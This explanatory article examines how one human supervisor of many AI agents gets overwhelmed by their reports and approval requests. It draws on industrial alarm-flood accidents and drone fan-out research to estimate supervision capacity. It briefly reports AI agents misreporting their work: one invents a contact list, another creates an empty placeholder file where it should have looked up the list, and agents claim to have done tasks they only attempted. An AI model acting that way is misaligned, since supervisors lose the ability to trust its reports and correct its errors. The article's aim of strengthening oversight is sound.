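# Explanation Overload When One Person Supervises Many AI Agents

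## What explanation overload is and who faces it

Explanation overload occurs when a person who oversees AI systems receives more reports, reasons and requests from them than one person can read and judge. It arises because one person can now set many AI agents to work at once. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools such as a browser, a command line or an email account. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, an early 2026 study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses nearly the same definition. The supervisor is the person responsible for noticing and correcting what a group of agents does wrong, and the fleet is all the agents one supervisor is responsible for at once.

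Suppose a software engineer supervises twenty agents for an hour as they fix bugs, move a customer database to a new format and sort the team's email. Each agent sends two 150-word progress reports and three requests for permission, each with a 100-word explanation. Five agents also finish a job and each submit a 600-word summary. That makes 15,000 words, which take an hour to read at 250 words a minute, before the engineer checks any of the work. Deciding the sixty requests at twenty seconds each adds another twenty minutes. These numbers are invented but fairly modest.

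At about 10:20, one of the database agents asks to delete a table, saying nothing uses it any more. This is roughly the twentieth request of the hour. It arrives between one request to install a package and another to run some tests, and all three look alike on the screen.

A message like this is a flag, because it asks the supervisor to look at something an agent has done or is about to do. It is also an approval prompt, because the action waits until the engineer accepts or refuses it. The hundred words about the table are an explanation, which is an account, from the agent or another system, of an action and the reasons for it. An alarm, an older term from control rooms, is a signal of an abnormal condition that needs a timely response from the operator. Most of the messages the engineer receives are not alarms, since a progress report usually describes nothing abnormal and few of the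 requests are urgent. But the operators in the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Milford Haven in 1994 also had more signals than they could take in, so their experience is relevant here.

An explanation takes attention whether or not it is true, because the engineer cannot tell a sound reason for deleting the table from an unsound one without reading it. Reading is not enough either, since a fluent wrong explanation reads much like a right one. To check the explanation, the engineer would have to recall what this agent, out of twenty, was supposed to be doing, and then find out which programs still query the table. If the table really is unused, this work ends in the same approval the engineer could have given immediately. More reliable agents therefore do little, by themselves, to lighten the load, because when more of their proposals are sound, more of the reading leaves the decision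 unchanged.

The number of messages grows in proportion to the number of agents, but the supervisor's reading time stays the same. In the example, each agent takes four minutes of the engineer's hour, so fifteen agents fill it. Twenty-five agents create a hundred minutes of work per hour.

### Unread, misunderstood, or approved by habit

Past that point, the engineer may leave some messages unread. The engineer opens approval prompts first, because agents sit idle until they get an answer, while progress reports pile up. One of those reports might mention a changed password setting, but wording it better would not help, since nobody opens it.

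A supervisor can also read everything and fail to understand it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe one form of this as "oversight illegibility" in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an analysis that Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government's industry department. Every action is in the log and makes sense by itself, but the reader cannot work out what the system as a whole did, because the planning is spread across many agents. They recount an experiment in which several agents, each with its own computer and email account, had to organise an event. One agent, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another, Claude Sonnet, was supposed to look up the list but instead created an empty file with a suitable name. Every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed, and four agents spent four days searching for the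 list. The humans knew that there was no list and repeatedly told the agents so. A supervisor who did not know this, and first saw the file mentioned in another agent's progress report, would have had to trace it back through two agents to discover that the list did not exist.

A supervisor may also approve requests by habit, clicking through the forty-first because the first forty were harmless. Reid and colleagues name two mechanisms. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it against other evidence. Reviewers who trust the system stop keeping track of the task themselves, so they have nothing to compare the output against when it is wrong. In decision fatigue, repeated decisions reduce scrutiny until review becomes a reflex. The two probably need different remedies, because a break might restore a tired reviewer but would not make a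 reviewer who trusts the agent start checking.

Habitual approval is also the hardest of these failures to see from outside. Unread reports leave a visible backlog, and a confused supervisor may ask questions. But when a supervisor approves sixty requests by reflex, the records show sixty human decisions, which looks like proper oversight to an auditor.

### Approving beforehand and watching

A supervisor can approve each action in advance, or let the agents go ahead, watch what they do and step in when something looks wrong. The two arrangements differ most when the supervisor does nothing, because an unanswered approval prompt blocks the action, while an unanswered flag lets an action already under way continue.

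Approval therefore suits deleting the table, since the engineer may be unable to get it back. But it requires a decision for every action, and the agent has to wait for each one. Watching takes less work because the supervisor can skip some actions, but it works only if the supervisor notices a problem in time and can still do something about it. Reid and colleagues treat the ability to act as a separate safeguard. Reviewers need the authority to stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools or roll back what it has prepared; otherwise they can approve but "cannot meaningfully intervene". Noticing in time is difficult because, as the computer scientist Foster (2026) observes in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, an agent in continuous operation acts between the moments when anyone looks. The choices that led to a problem may be long past by the time it shows.

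People with more experience of agents seem to lean towards watching them. *Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (2026), a short summary of Anthropic's study of millions of interactions with its coding agent Claude Code, reports that experienced users both grant the agent more autonomy and actively monitor it. According to The Decoder, a news site, Anthropic told policymakers that requiring manual approval of every action would create friction without necessarily improving safety. Anthropic sells these agents and so has an interest in less friction, but the argument has some force, since people who are prompted for every action can easily start approving by reflex. It does not show that watching is safer, however, because usage data can show that people step in but reveal much less about what they overlook.

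### How many agents people run

Twenty agents is still an unusual number. *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, an undated Jellyfish Research analysis written after a September 2025 post it cites, offers the most direct count. It counted how many Claude Code sessions each user had active at the same time over thirty days. At their peak, 84% of users ran one or two, 11.4% ran three, and 4.7% ran four or more. Even that last group spent about four fifths of their active time with a single agent. Only 2.5% of companies reached the top tier, where the median user's peak is above six.

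The analysts suspect that limited attention holds people back, though they say they cannot verify it. Their count covers one product and leaves out the sub-agents that a session can start on its own, so those shares are better read as minimums. Someone with a single window open may already be running several agents.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Park (2026), in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean account of the study, explains that the count includes sub-agents, leaves out waits of more than thirty minutes and assumes a forty-hour week for each person. On those terms, the average employee is responsible for 240 agent-hours a week, equivalent to six agents running throughout working hours. In the research organisation, the ratio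 was nineteen to one.

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long it would take to read everything the agents write, assuming 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026) gives their results by department in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*.

| Department | Hours needed to read one week's agent output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
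| Engineering and research | 424 |

An engineer who spent a forty-hour week only reading would get through less than a tenth of the output. The estimate is an upper limit on the reading load, because it counts all the text in the sessions, presumably including code, and even a careful supervisor would not need to read all of it.

The study also found a change in how staff use Claude. In Fortune, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reported that "meta-work" had risen from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions, and took this as a sign that managing agents is becoming a job in itself. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), in *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, dates the rise from autumn 2025 to spring 2026. Calling the 22% time spent supervising agents would be a slight overstatement, because a share of sessions need not equal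 a share of anyone's day and the category includes other work. Park explains that an automatic classifier went through a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries and picked out planning and review for other agents, monitoring and dashboards, but also writing reusable instructions for Claude, which is supervision only in a loose sense, and documenting working methods. According to Wallstreetcn, most of the growth did come from managing agents, for instance by having them review one another's work.

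In the same study, agents in interactive sessions spent about 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person, either to approve an action or to give new instructions after they had finished. Staff clearly felt the pressure. Hochstein quotes an engineer who compared the agents to children who raise every matter with the same alarm, saying "I need my juice box opened and it's an emergency" in the same tone as a child with a bleeding finger. Hochstein notes that the study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. For safety, a waiting agent is close to the best case because it is doing nothing. The risk comes when someone treats the 80% as a problem and tries to reduce it by answering faster.

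Anthropic is a poor guide to the ordinary workplace because it builds the agents, has reorganised its work around them, and tripled in size within a year. It also released only aggregate figures, so, as Park points out, nobody outside can reproduce the results. Still, Claude Code users in general use it heavily, averaging twenty hours a week according to Anthropic's report on sessions from October 2025 to April 2026.

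### Saturation and the allocation of attention

None of these figures shows how many supervisors have stopped reading. Reid and colleagues call that condition "oversight saturation," in which agents act faster and on a larger scale than their supervisors can follow, and each added agent compounds the activity. They warn that it can set in unnoticed, long before any particular failure gets through. They add that reviewers disengage and may, over time, lose the skills and knowledge they need to judge the work. If that is right, cutting the messages to a manageable number would not immediately restore supervision, because the supervisor would have become worse at it. The account draws on older research about people and automation. Reid and colleagues offer no measurements of their own on supervisors of AI agents, so it remains a well-founded expectation.

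Foster treats the same limit as a design problem. Most software assumes that a person gives a command and the computer carries it out. When agents run for hours or days, the person's role shifts to supervising, and no one can follow hundreds of agents in detail. The supervisor has to decide which agents deserve scrutiny and which behaviour warrants stepping in. Foster therefore calls for an escalation policy, a set of criteria for when an agent should pause for a person and when it should carry on. These criteria must balance the delay and drain of an interruption against the risk of an irreversible mistake. The paper is a conceptual argument without experiments, and it leaves open how to set the criteria. For the engineer with eighty minutes of work to do in an hour, some messages will still go without proper attention, but someone can choose which ones before ten o'clock instead of leaving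 it to the order in which they arrive.

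## How control-room operators came to miss warnings

Control-room operators ran short of attention decades before anyone supervised AI agents. An operator uses panels or screens to monitor a plant too large to see directly, and depends on alarms to know where to look. After a serious accident, public investigators go through the plant's records almost minute by minute, so their reports show what the operators had in front of them and how they responded. Bursts of alarms that operators handle well don't lead to public inquiries, so the reports show how people come to miss warnings but give little idea of how often it happens.

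### Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, mechanical faults upset a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve correctly opened to release it. When the pressure fell, the valve failed to close, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that human failures turned a minor incident into the worst accident commercial nuclear power had yet had.

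The operators did not know that the valve was open. A light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it, and they took this to mean that it had closed. The plant had installed the light a year earlier, after the valve had stuck open once before. The operators also saw the water level rising in one part of the system and feared that the whole system was filling up, so they cut the emergency cooling water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The President's Commission found that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if they had left the water running.

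Over 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones or pick out those that mattered. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than an hour behind events and at one point jammed. Some of the indicators the operators needed were on the back of the control panel. Burns and Roe, which designed the plant, had recognised the danger of too many alarms during design, but nobody solved the problem. The firm had also never systematically worked through how the control room would serve in a serious accident. An operator complained to his superiors about the room after an incident in April 1978, but the utility changed nothing.

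Many alarms were lit on ordinary days too. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission that there had never been fewer than 52. With that many always lit, a lit alarm is no longer a reason to act, and an operator has to remember which ones were on yesterday to recognise a new one. The plant's procedures also required operators to close a backup valve if the pipe that carried the relief valve's discharge went above 130°F. The pipe had been well above that for weeks, and they had left the backup valve open. So on the morning of the accident, a hot pipe probably looked normal, even though it was some of the best evidence that the light was misleading.

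The commission lists the alarms among several faults in the control room, and gives at least as much weight to poor training, confusing procedures and warnings that never reached the plant. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, another plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators there had also interfered with the emergency cooling. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, one of the manufacturer's senior engineers urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but it sent none. Fewer alarms might have given the operators more time to doubt the valve light, but would not have corrected it.

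### Milford Haven

Fifteen years later, alarms had largely moved from lamps on a panel to lists on a computer screen. On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units of the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and lightning started a fire that forced the staff to shut down the crude oil unit. According to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the staff also shut down every unit of the neighbouring cracking plant that morning except the cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. They tried to keep the cracker running.

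Pumps were sending liquid hydrocarbons into a vessel in this unit. The valve on the vessel's outlet had failed shut, but the control system showed it as open. The liquid filled the vessel and escaped through the pressure relief system into the line to the flare, the burner that disposes of waste gas. A drum on that line was meant to catch small amounts of liquid, but this was more than it could handle. Liquid entered the drum's outlet pipe, which broke. About 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour escaped, reached a source of ignition about 110 metres away and exploded, roughly five hours after the trouble began. The last fires went out on the Tuesday evening.

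The valve reading was wrong in much the same way as the light at Three Mile Island. An operator could still have detected the fault by comparing the flow into and out of the vessel, since more flowing in than out would mean liquid was accumulating. But the screens showed no overview of the process, so the two operators would presumably have had to compare readings from separate displays while handling everything else.

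According to HSE's full investigation report, published in 1997, a new alarm arrived every two to three seconds as the upset went on. In the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms. Even if they had split these evenly, each would have had less than five seconds to read, understand and act on each alarm. Engineers commonly define an alarm flood, a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can handle them, as more than ten alarms in ten minutes. The alarms before the explosion arrived at about twenty-five times that rate. A critical alarm apparently went unseen for some 25 minutes, during which 500 to 750 others could have arrived at one every two to three seconds.

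Alarm priorities probably helped the operators very little, because the engineers had set 87% of the system's roughly 2,040 alarms to high priority. If the alarms in those last minutes came in the same proportions, about 239 of the 275 were high priority, so looking at those first would have spared the operators few alarms. Each setting may well have been defensible when an engineer chose it, since any one of those conditions could matter, but the problem arose because the engineers made nearly two thousand such choices separately.

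Process Engineering's *Managing alarms to eliminate overload* (2002), a trade magazine article, goes further and argues that the safety culture that grew up after an earlier British disaster, at Flixborough in 1974, itself contributed to the accident. That is one magazine's interpretation, but engineers do have an incentive to add alarms. Adding one visibly deals with a hazard, and it is the operator who has an extra line to read during a future emergency.

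As at Three Mile Island, the alarms were only part of the problem. HSE says the number of alarms made the operators' response less effective, but it also blames poor maintenance, a modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and the decision to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

### Missing warnings at Buncefield and on the Deepwater Horizon

Fewer alarms would have helped the operators at Milford Haven, but the control room at Buncefield, an oil depot north of London, got none. *Buncefield*, an official account by the Competent Authority, the British regulators of major industrial hazards, describes how a pipeline was filling Tank 912 with petrol on the night of 10 December 2005. At 3:05 the next morning the tank's gauge stuck. The level on the screen stopped rising while the tank kept filling, and the three alarms that depended on the gauge could not sound.

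A separate switch, set higher in the tank, should then have sounded a final alarm and closed the valves. It needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. The contractors who installed it seem to have thought the padlock was only meant to stop tampering, and left it off, which disabled the switch. At 5:37 petrol began to spill from the vents in the tank's roof. Passers-by and waiting tanker drivers noticed the cloud of vapour and alerted the staff. Someone pressed the fire alarm at 6:01, which started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably set off the explosion. The explosion injured more than forty people, and the fire burned for five days.

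For two and a half hours, the screen showed a constant level in Tank 912 while petrol was flowing into it. The supervisors missed this because they relied on alarms instead of following the level themselves. Their single screen could also fully display only one tank at a time, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack, behind four others. Relying on alarms is a sensible way to save attention if the alarms work, but this gauge had stuck fourteen times since the end of August, and the staff did not always log it. Sometimes they raised the gauge to the top and let it settle again, which got it moving without fixing the cause.

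According to the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, the gauge system let staff enter the movement they expected in a tank and could warn them if the actual level did something else, such as staying flat. Apparently nobody had set this up correctly for Tank 912 that night. The Competent Authority mentions a similar check only as a feature of later versions, so it is unclear how much it could have helped the supervisors.

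The Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing eleven people, has a reputation as another case of silent alarms. That reputation comes from the testimony of Mike Williams, a technician on the rig. According to the insurance news site Claims Journal (2010), he said the rig's general alarm was "inhibited" because managers "did not want people woke up at three o'clock in the morning" by false alarms. A false alarm on the rig meant a detector going off when no dangerous gas was present, and in the supervision of agents it means a flag raised on an acceptable action.

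The US Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) cites testimony from the chief electronics technician that the crew routinely set some individual detectors to an inhibited mode. A detector in this mode still reported gas to the control panel but sounded no alarm. The general alarm, which calls the whole crew, was separate and always had to be sounded by hand.

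Several gas alarms reached the bridge of the Deepwater Horizon as the well blew out, and nobody shut down the engines, although doing so at once might have prevented or delayed an explosion in the engine room area. The US Coast Guard found that the crew had neither training nor procedures for deciding when gas alarms called for a shutdown. It also found that they did not sound the general alarm after two detectors had gone off, though standard procedure required it. The rig's owner, Transocean, disputed the criticism in Oil & Gas Journal's *Transocean criticizes USCG draft report on Deepwater Horizon*, maintaining that the alarm system was fully functioning and that someone did sound the general alarm after the detectors sent their signals. Both accounts can be true if that person acted later than the procedure required.

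The decision to shut down the engines was deliberately left to a person. Thirteen of the rig's 27 combustible gas detectors triggered automatic responses, such as cutting power to the affected area, according to the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body. For the engine-room detectors, a crew member had to confirm the alarm first, because the engines held the rig in position over the well and stopping them might have set it adrift. That was a good reason to involve a person, but the arrangement left a difficult decision to someone with no instructions for making it and very little time.

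The Deepwater Horizon better illustrates what false alarms do in the months before an accident than it does the danger of too little warning. People who get tired of false alarms turn the alarms down, and may then miss real warnings. An audit in September 2009 had also found that the fire and gas panel in the driller's cabin showed numerous active alarms and faults, and that the two drillers on duty were unaware of them. That panel was similar to the 52 lamps at Three Mile Island.

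### The alarm standards

The accident at Milford Haven drew the British process industry's attention to alarms, and in 1999 the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) published EEMUA 191, a guide to designing and managing them. The fourth edition, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), distinguishes alarms from alerts, events and prompts, which are other messages a control system can produce. In the United States, the International Society of Automation drew on the guide for its 2009 standard, ISA-18.2, which the International Electrotechnical Commission extended into an international standard, IEC 62682, in 2014. Both standards treat alarms as something a plant must manage for as long as it runs. The guidance that developed around them includes target alarm rates, the share of alarms that should have each priority, and remedies for alarm floods.

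HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* requires every alarm to be useful to the operator and to have a defined response, and alarm levels to leave enough time to carry that response out. Anyone adding an alarm therefore has to work out what the operator should do when it sounds. Many of the 52 alarms that were always lit at Three Mile Island would presumably have failed this test, since the operators lived with them and did nothing. The gas alarms on the Deepwater Horizon's bridge would have failed too, because the crew had no procedure for when to stop the engines. By this standard, both are faults in the design of the job, and it makes little sense to blame the person on duty for inattention.

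The test helps less when a sensor has failed. Buncefield exploded six years after the guide first appeared. Tank 912 had three sensibly ordered alarm levels, but each of the eight supervisors used them differently, and when storage space was tight they sometimes let a tank fill past the highest one. Written procedures gave them no guidance on when that was acceptable. A company can have a standard that calls for testing alarms and defining responses, and still do neither. These documents show what the industry agreed on after its accidents, but their publication is not evidence that operators now miss fewer warnings.

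### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

Much of this applies to the software engineer with twenty agents. In both settings, one cause can set off many messages at once. If a shared password expires, all twenty agents may report a problem within the same minute, just as one storm set off alarms across the refinery. The Anthropic engineer who complained about juice boxes was in effect describing a system in which 87% of alarms are high priority. A supervisor who looks at an agent only when it sends a flag is also working to alarms. An agent that has misunderstood its task without detecting the mistake won't send a flag, so the supervisor won't check it.

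A refinery can run quietly for months and then produce 275 alarms in eleven minutes, whereas the engineer gets sixty requests in a normal hour. Routine is what wears a supervisor down, so alarm floods may be less relevant to the supervisor's ordinary day than the lamps that were always lit.

Agents' flags also come with written explanations, whereas a plant alarm is usually a few words and a number showing that a measurement has crossed a limit. If each of the 275 alarms at Milford Haven had carried a hundred-word explanation, the two operators would have had 27,500 words to read in less than eleven minutes. Splitting the reading evenly, they would have needed 55 minutes each at 250 words a minute. Agents can therefore overload a person with far fewer messages than a refinery can. But an explanation can contain the diagnosis that the operators at Milford Haven had to work out for themselves,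 and the supervisor can ask the agent questions.

Prose also makes the rule about defined responses harder to apply. The engineers at Milford Haven had a list of about 2,040 alarms and could in principle have written a response for each. Agents compose their flags as they go, so nobody has a complete list. An organisation can instead define responses for kinds of action, such as deleting data or sending money, but some flags will fit none of them.

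Agents are much easier to stop than a refinery or a drilling rig. A refinery full of hot hydrocarbons takes time and care to shut down, and stopping the engines on the Deepwater Horizon carried its own dangers. A supervisor who has fallen behind can pause all twenty agents and catch up, which is probably the greatest advantage supervisors of agents have over control-room operators. Pausing helps less when an agent is halfway through moving a customer database, since a half-finished move can be worse than finishing it or never starting. It also helps only if supervisors are willing to do it. At Milford Haven, the staff tried to keep the unit going when they should have shut it down, and a company that counts idle agents as waste gives its supervisors a similar reason to keep agents running.

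The comparison is weakest when it comes to checking whether a report is true. Plant instruments do give false readings, and a valve that was not in the position shown was central to two of these accidents. But people could check for the physical effects, because a stuck valve heats a pipe and liquid that does not leave a vessel accumulates in it. The light at Three Mile Island would also have misled anyone in the same way every time the valve stuck, so one good test could have exposed the fault. An agent's account of its work may be right nineteen times and wrong the twentieth, and an agent that misunderstood the task is likely to repeat the misunderstanding when it describes the result. It may also report that it has done something it only attempted, which is the same fault the valve light had.

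The supervisor needs some equivalent of the hot pipe, meaning evidence that does not come from the agent. For the table that an agent proposes to delete, this could be the database's own record of which programs have queried the table in the past month, provided the agent cannot edit that record. For a database move, it could be a count of the rows before and after. Somebody also has to make sure that the check works. Tank 912's second, independent source of warning had been useless since its last test.

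## Estimating how many agents one person can supervise

Comparing an agent's report with the database's records takes time, and a supervisor with more agents has less time for each. Robotics researchers faced the same problem two decades ago, when armed forces needed two people to operate a single drone such as the Predator and wanted one person to control several. The researchers' formulas can be applied to AI agents fairly easily. But the experiments behind them used robots and simulated drones, so any estimate for AI agents is a first guess to check against how many agents people can supervise in practice.

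### Neglect time and interaction time

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) proposed a measure called fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once. Fan-out depends on neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to restore acceptable performance.

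Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose an agent can work alone for 30 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of the supervisor's time. While it works, the supervisor can attend to ten other agents for 3 minutes each, which makes eleven agents in total.

Interaction time is hard to measure because most of the work is mental. Olsen and Goodrich prefer the term "interaction effort", since a person may be thinking about a robot without touching the controls. Similarly, the time between opening an approval prompt and answering it leaves out any thinking the supervisor does before or afterwards.

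Neglect time is even harder to estimate. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, describe two ways it can end. A drone may suddenly lose an engine, or its navigation system may slowly drift until the drone is off course. An agent that stops to ask a question is like the first drone, and an agent that has misunderstood its task is like the second. If an agent goes wrong after 12 minutes but doesn't ask for help until 30 minutes, its neglect time is 12 minutes and the fan-out is five, rather than the eleven estimated from the log of approval prompts.

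The supervisor's trust also affects the measurement. Olsen and Goodrich found that people often stepped in before a robot had detected any problem, and expected them to do so sooner when they did not trust the robot. Capacity estimates based on how long supervisors leave their agents alone will therefore be higher for trusting supervisors, whether or not the agents deserve that trust.

Even if agents can work alone for longer, one person cannot always run more of them. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. It might work independently for a long time, but writing the instructions could take so much effort that the person gains nothing. An agent that needs a ten-page specification has the same drawback. Slowing a robot down also lengthens its neglect time, but the robot usually gets no more done.

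Interaction effort also grows with the number of robots, because the person has to remember what each one is doing. If an interaction takes 3 minutes with two agents but 4 minutes with eleven, the fan-out falls to between eight and nine. There may also be too little separate work for every agent. Olsen and Goodrich point out that robots in a crowded space get in each other's way. Coding agents can do the same when they edit the same files.

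### Time lost to waiting

The formula is correct only if the supervisor turns to each agent the moment it needs attention. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to interaction time:

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

An agent may wait because the supervisor is busy with another or has not noticed a problem. In the earlier example, an average wait of 2 minutes reduces the fan-out from eleven to seven. The supervisor also needs time to recall what the agent was doing, which Cummings and Mitchell count as part of the interaction. They could not measure this time separately because their software recorded when someone selected a drone but not when that person understood its situation.

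In a test of the idea, twelve people, nine of whom had piloting experience, each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected changes of plan and the other with thirteen. Waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds, while waits caused by the supervisor not noticing that a drone needed help averaged 264 seconds. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one.

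Including the waits cut the estimated capacity in the busier session by 36% to 67%, depending on how the software supported the operator. Cuts of that size would lower an estimate of eleven agents to between four and seven. Even for the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired their weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds, the estimate fell by 36%.

Another version showed upcoming busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. Its users became absorbed in improving the schedule and lost track of the drones. A dashboard that constantly suggests ways to reorganise a fleet of agents could have the same effect. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against applying them to other kinds of work. *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings,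 2010) supports the general pattern with a larger experiment. Among its 74 participants, vehicles waited longer for attention when their operator was busier.

A drone keeps flying while it waits, so waiting is more dangerous for it than for an agent paused at an approval prompt. But most of the waiting in the experiment came from problems nobody had noticed, and agents can have those too. This is a good reason to include waiting time in the estimate even when the agents' output is not urgent.

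### How busy a supervisor can be

Eleven agents that each need 3 minutes in every 33 take up all of the supervisor's time. Utilisation, the share of time spent handling flags and agents, is then 100%. Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier research in which performance fell markedly above 70% utilisation. With that limit, the supervisor could take on seven agents.

The 70% figure predates its use for drones. In their 2011 conference paper *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization*, Lee, Kolling and Lewis trace it to a 1978 study of air traffic control by Schmidt, who found that delays grew rapidly as controllers went from 65% to 75% busy. Cummings and Guerlain found a similar limit in 2007 among people redirecting cruise missiles, and it appeared again in a 2010 drone study. In *A Systems-Theoretic Computational Model of Human Performance* (2024), Nneji and Cummings used utilisation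 as the main measure of workload in a simulator of railway dispatchers. They cite research suggesting that performance is more likely to suffer above 70% or below 30%.

Queueing theory explains why delays grow so quickly as a supervisor gets busier. In the simplest model, requests arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to handle. The average wait before the supervisor starts on a request is the average handling time multiplied by u ÷ (1 − u), where u is utilisation, the fraction of time the supervisor is busy. If requests take 2 minutes to handle on average, the average wait is 2 minutes at 50% utilisation, nearly 5 minutes at 70% and 18 minutes at 90%. Real agents would probably wait somewhat less, because an agent that is waiting for a reply stops sending new requests.

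Longer delays do not necessarily mean more mistakes. Lee and colleagues asked 28 people recruited from a university to set the speed of incoming aircraft in a simplified air traffic control game to prevent collisions. Errors rose steadily with utilisation, without a sudden jump at 70%. The line fitted to their data gives an error rate of about 33% at 70% utilisation and 36% at 90%. The effects did not seem to build up between stretches of work, even when the breaks lasted only about eight seconds. But each trial took at most twenty minutes, so we can infer little from this about a full working day.

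Seventy per cent utilisation is best treated as a planning allowance, which leaves eighteen minutes in every hour for unexpected problems. A supervisor at 72% is not suddenly in trouble. Reducing the eleven agents to account for waiting time and then taking 70% of the result would count some of the lost capacity twice, because a busy supervisor is one cause of waiting.

### A load budget for twenty agents

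The engineer with twenty agents can use these figures to estimate how much review time the agents need. Each agent sends three requests an hour. Suppose each request takes 2 minutes to read and check, since twenty seconds leaves no time to check whether a program still uses the table that an agent wants to delete. Twenty agents then need 120 minutes of review every hour.

At 70% utilisation, the engineer has 42 minutes an hour for requests, enough to handle 21, or about one per agent. If every agent keeps sending three an hour, the engineer can supervise seven agents. The fan-out formula gives the same answer, since an agent that works for 18 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention has a fan-out of ten, and 70% of ten is seven. The organisation could employ three supervisors for the twenty agents or reduce the number of requests that reach the one it has.

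The answer depends heavily on the time each request takes.

| Time per request | Requests that fit in 42 minutes | Agents, at three requests an hour each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 126 | 42 |
| 1 minute | 42 | 14 |
| 2 minutes | 21 | 7 |
| 5 minutes | 8 | 2 |
| 10 minutes | 4 | 1 |

The first row shows that handling times taken from the records can be misleading. Someone who approves requests by reflex handles them very quickly, so the budget will appear to have room for 22 agents on top of the engineer's 20. It is better to time a sample of requests that the supervisor has actually checked, including a few difficult ones.

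The budget also covers only requests. The twenty agents in the example send forty progress reports and five final summaries an hour. These total 9,000 words, which take 36 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. That leaves 6 minutes for requests, enough for three of the sixty. An engineer who wants to supervise by approving actions will have to stop reading most of the reports or have the agents write far less.

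Supervision also starts before an agent's first request. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits before an agent started, planned the work with it, watched it and reviewed the results. If five agents each finish a task in an hour and the supervisor spends 3 minutes preparing each new one, preparation takes another 15 minutes, more than the 6 minutes left after reading in the example.

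The developers coped by settling for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some, for example, took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This shortens the review, so one person appears able to handle more agents, but code can pass its tests and still be broken. A budget should therefore state what the supervisor checks in the time allowed. Two minutes confirming that the tests passed and two minutes reading the change take up the same amount of the budget, but they are likely to catch different mistakes.

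### Alarm rates as a comparison

Published guidance for process plants sets targets for how many alarms an operator should receive. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide from a body within Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers, gives a target of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes. It classes about two as sub-optimal and more than two as poor. *Alarm Management By the Numbers*, a trade article by VanCamp, puts the maximum manageable long-term average at 12 an hour, or two every ten minutes, the rate the guide classes as sub-optimal.

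In an ordinary hour, the engineer gets sixty requests, or ten every ten minutes, which is at the threshold of an alarm flood. Even the 21 requests an hour that fit the budget come to three and a half every ten minutes, which would be poor by the guide's standards.

The difference comes mainly from the time each message is supposed to take. The IChemE Safety Centre allows an operator ten minutes to evaluate an alarm, correct the problem and see the plant begin to recover before taking on another. Approving a package installation usually requires no such follow-up, so a supervisor of agents may well handle more requests than an operator can handle alarms. Approving the move of a customer database is more like responding to an alarm, because someone should watch the move. At ten minutes each, only four such approvals fit into the hour.

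The alarm targets are less certain than their precision suggests. VanCamp, a product manager at the control-systems company Emerson and a voting member of the ISA-18.2 committee, writes that they rest largely on the practical experience of companies that helped to draft the standards. VanCamp adds that validating them will take more research into human performance, and advises plants to survey their own operators and alarm floods before setting limits. The IChemE Safety Centre likewise tells smaller plants and other industries to adjust the figures, and an organisation that runs AI agents has even more reason to do so.

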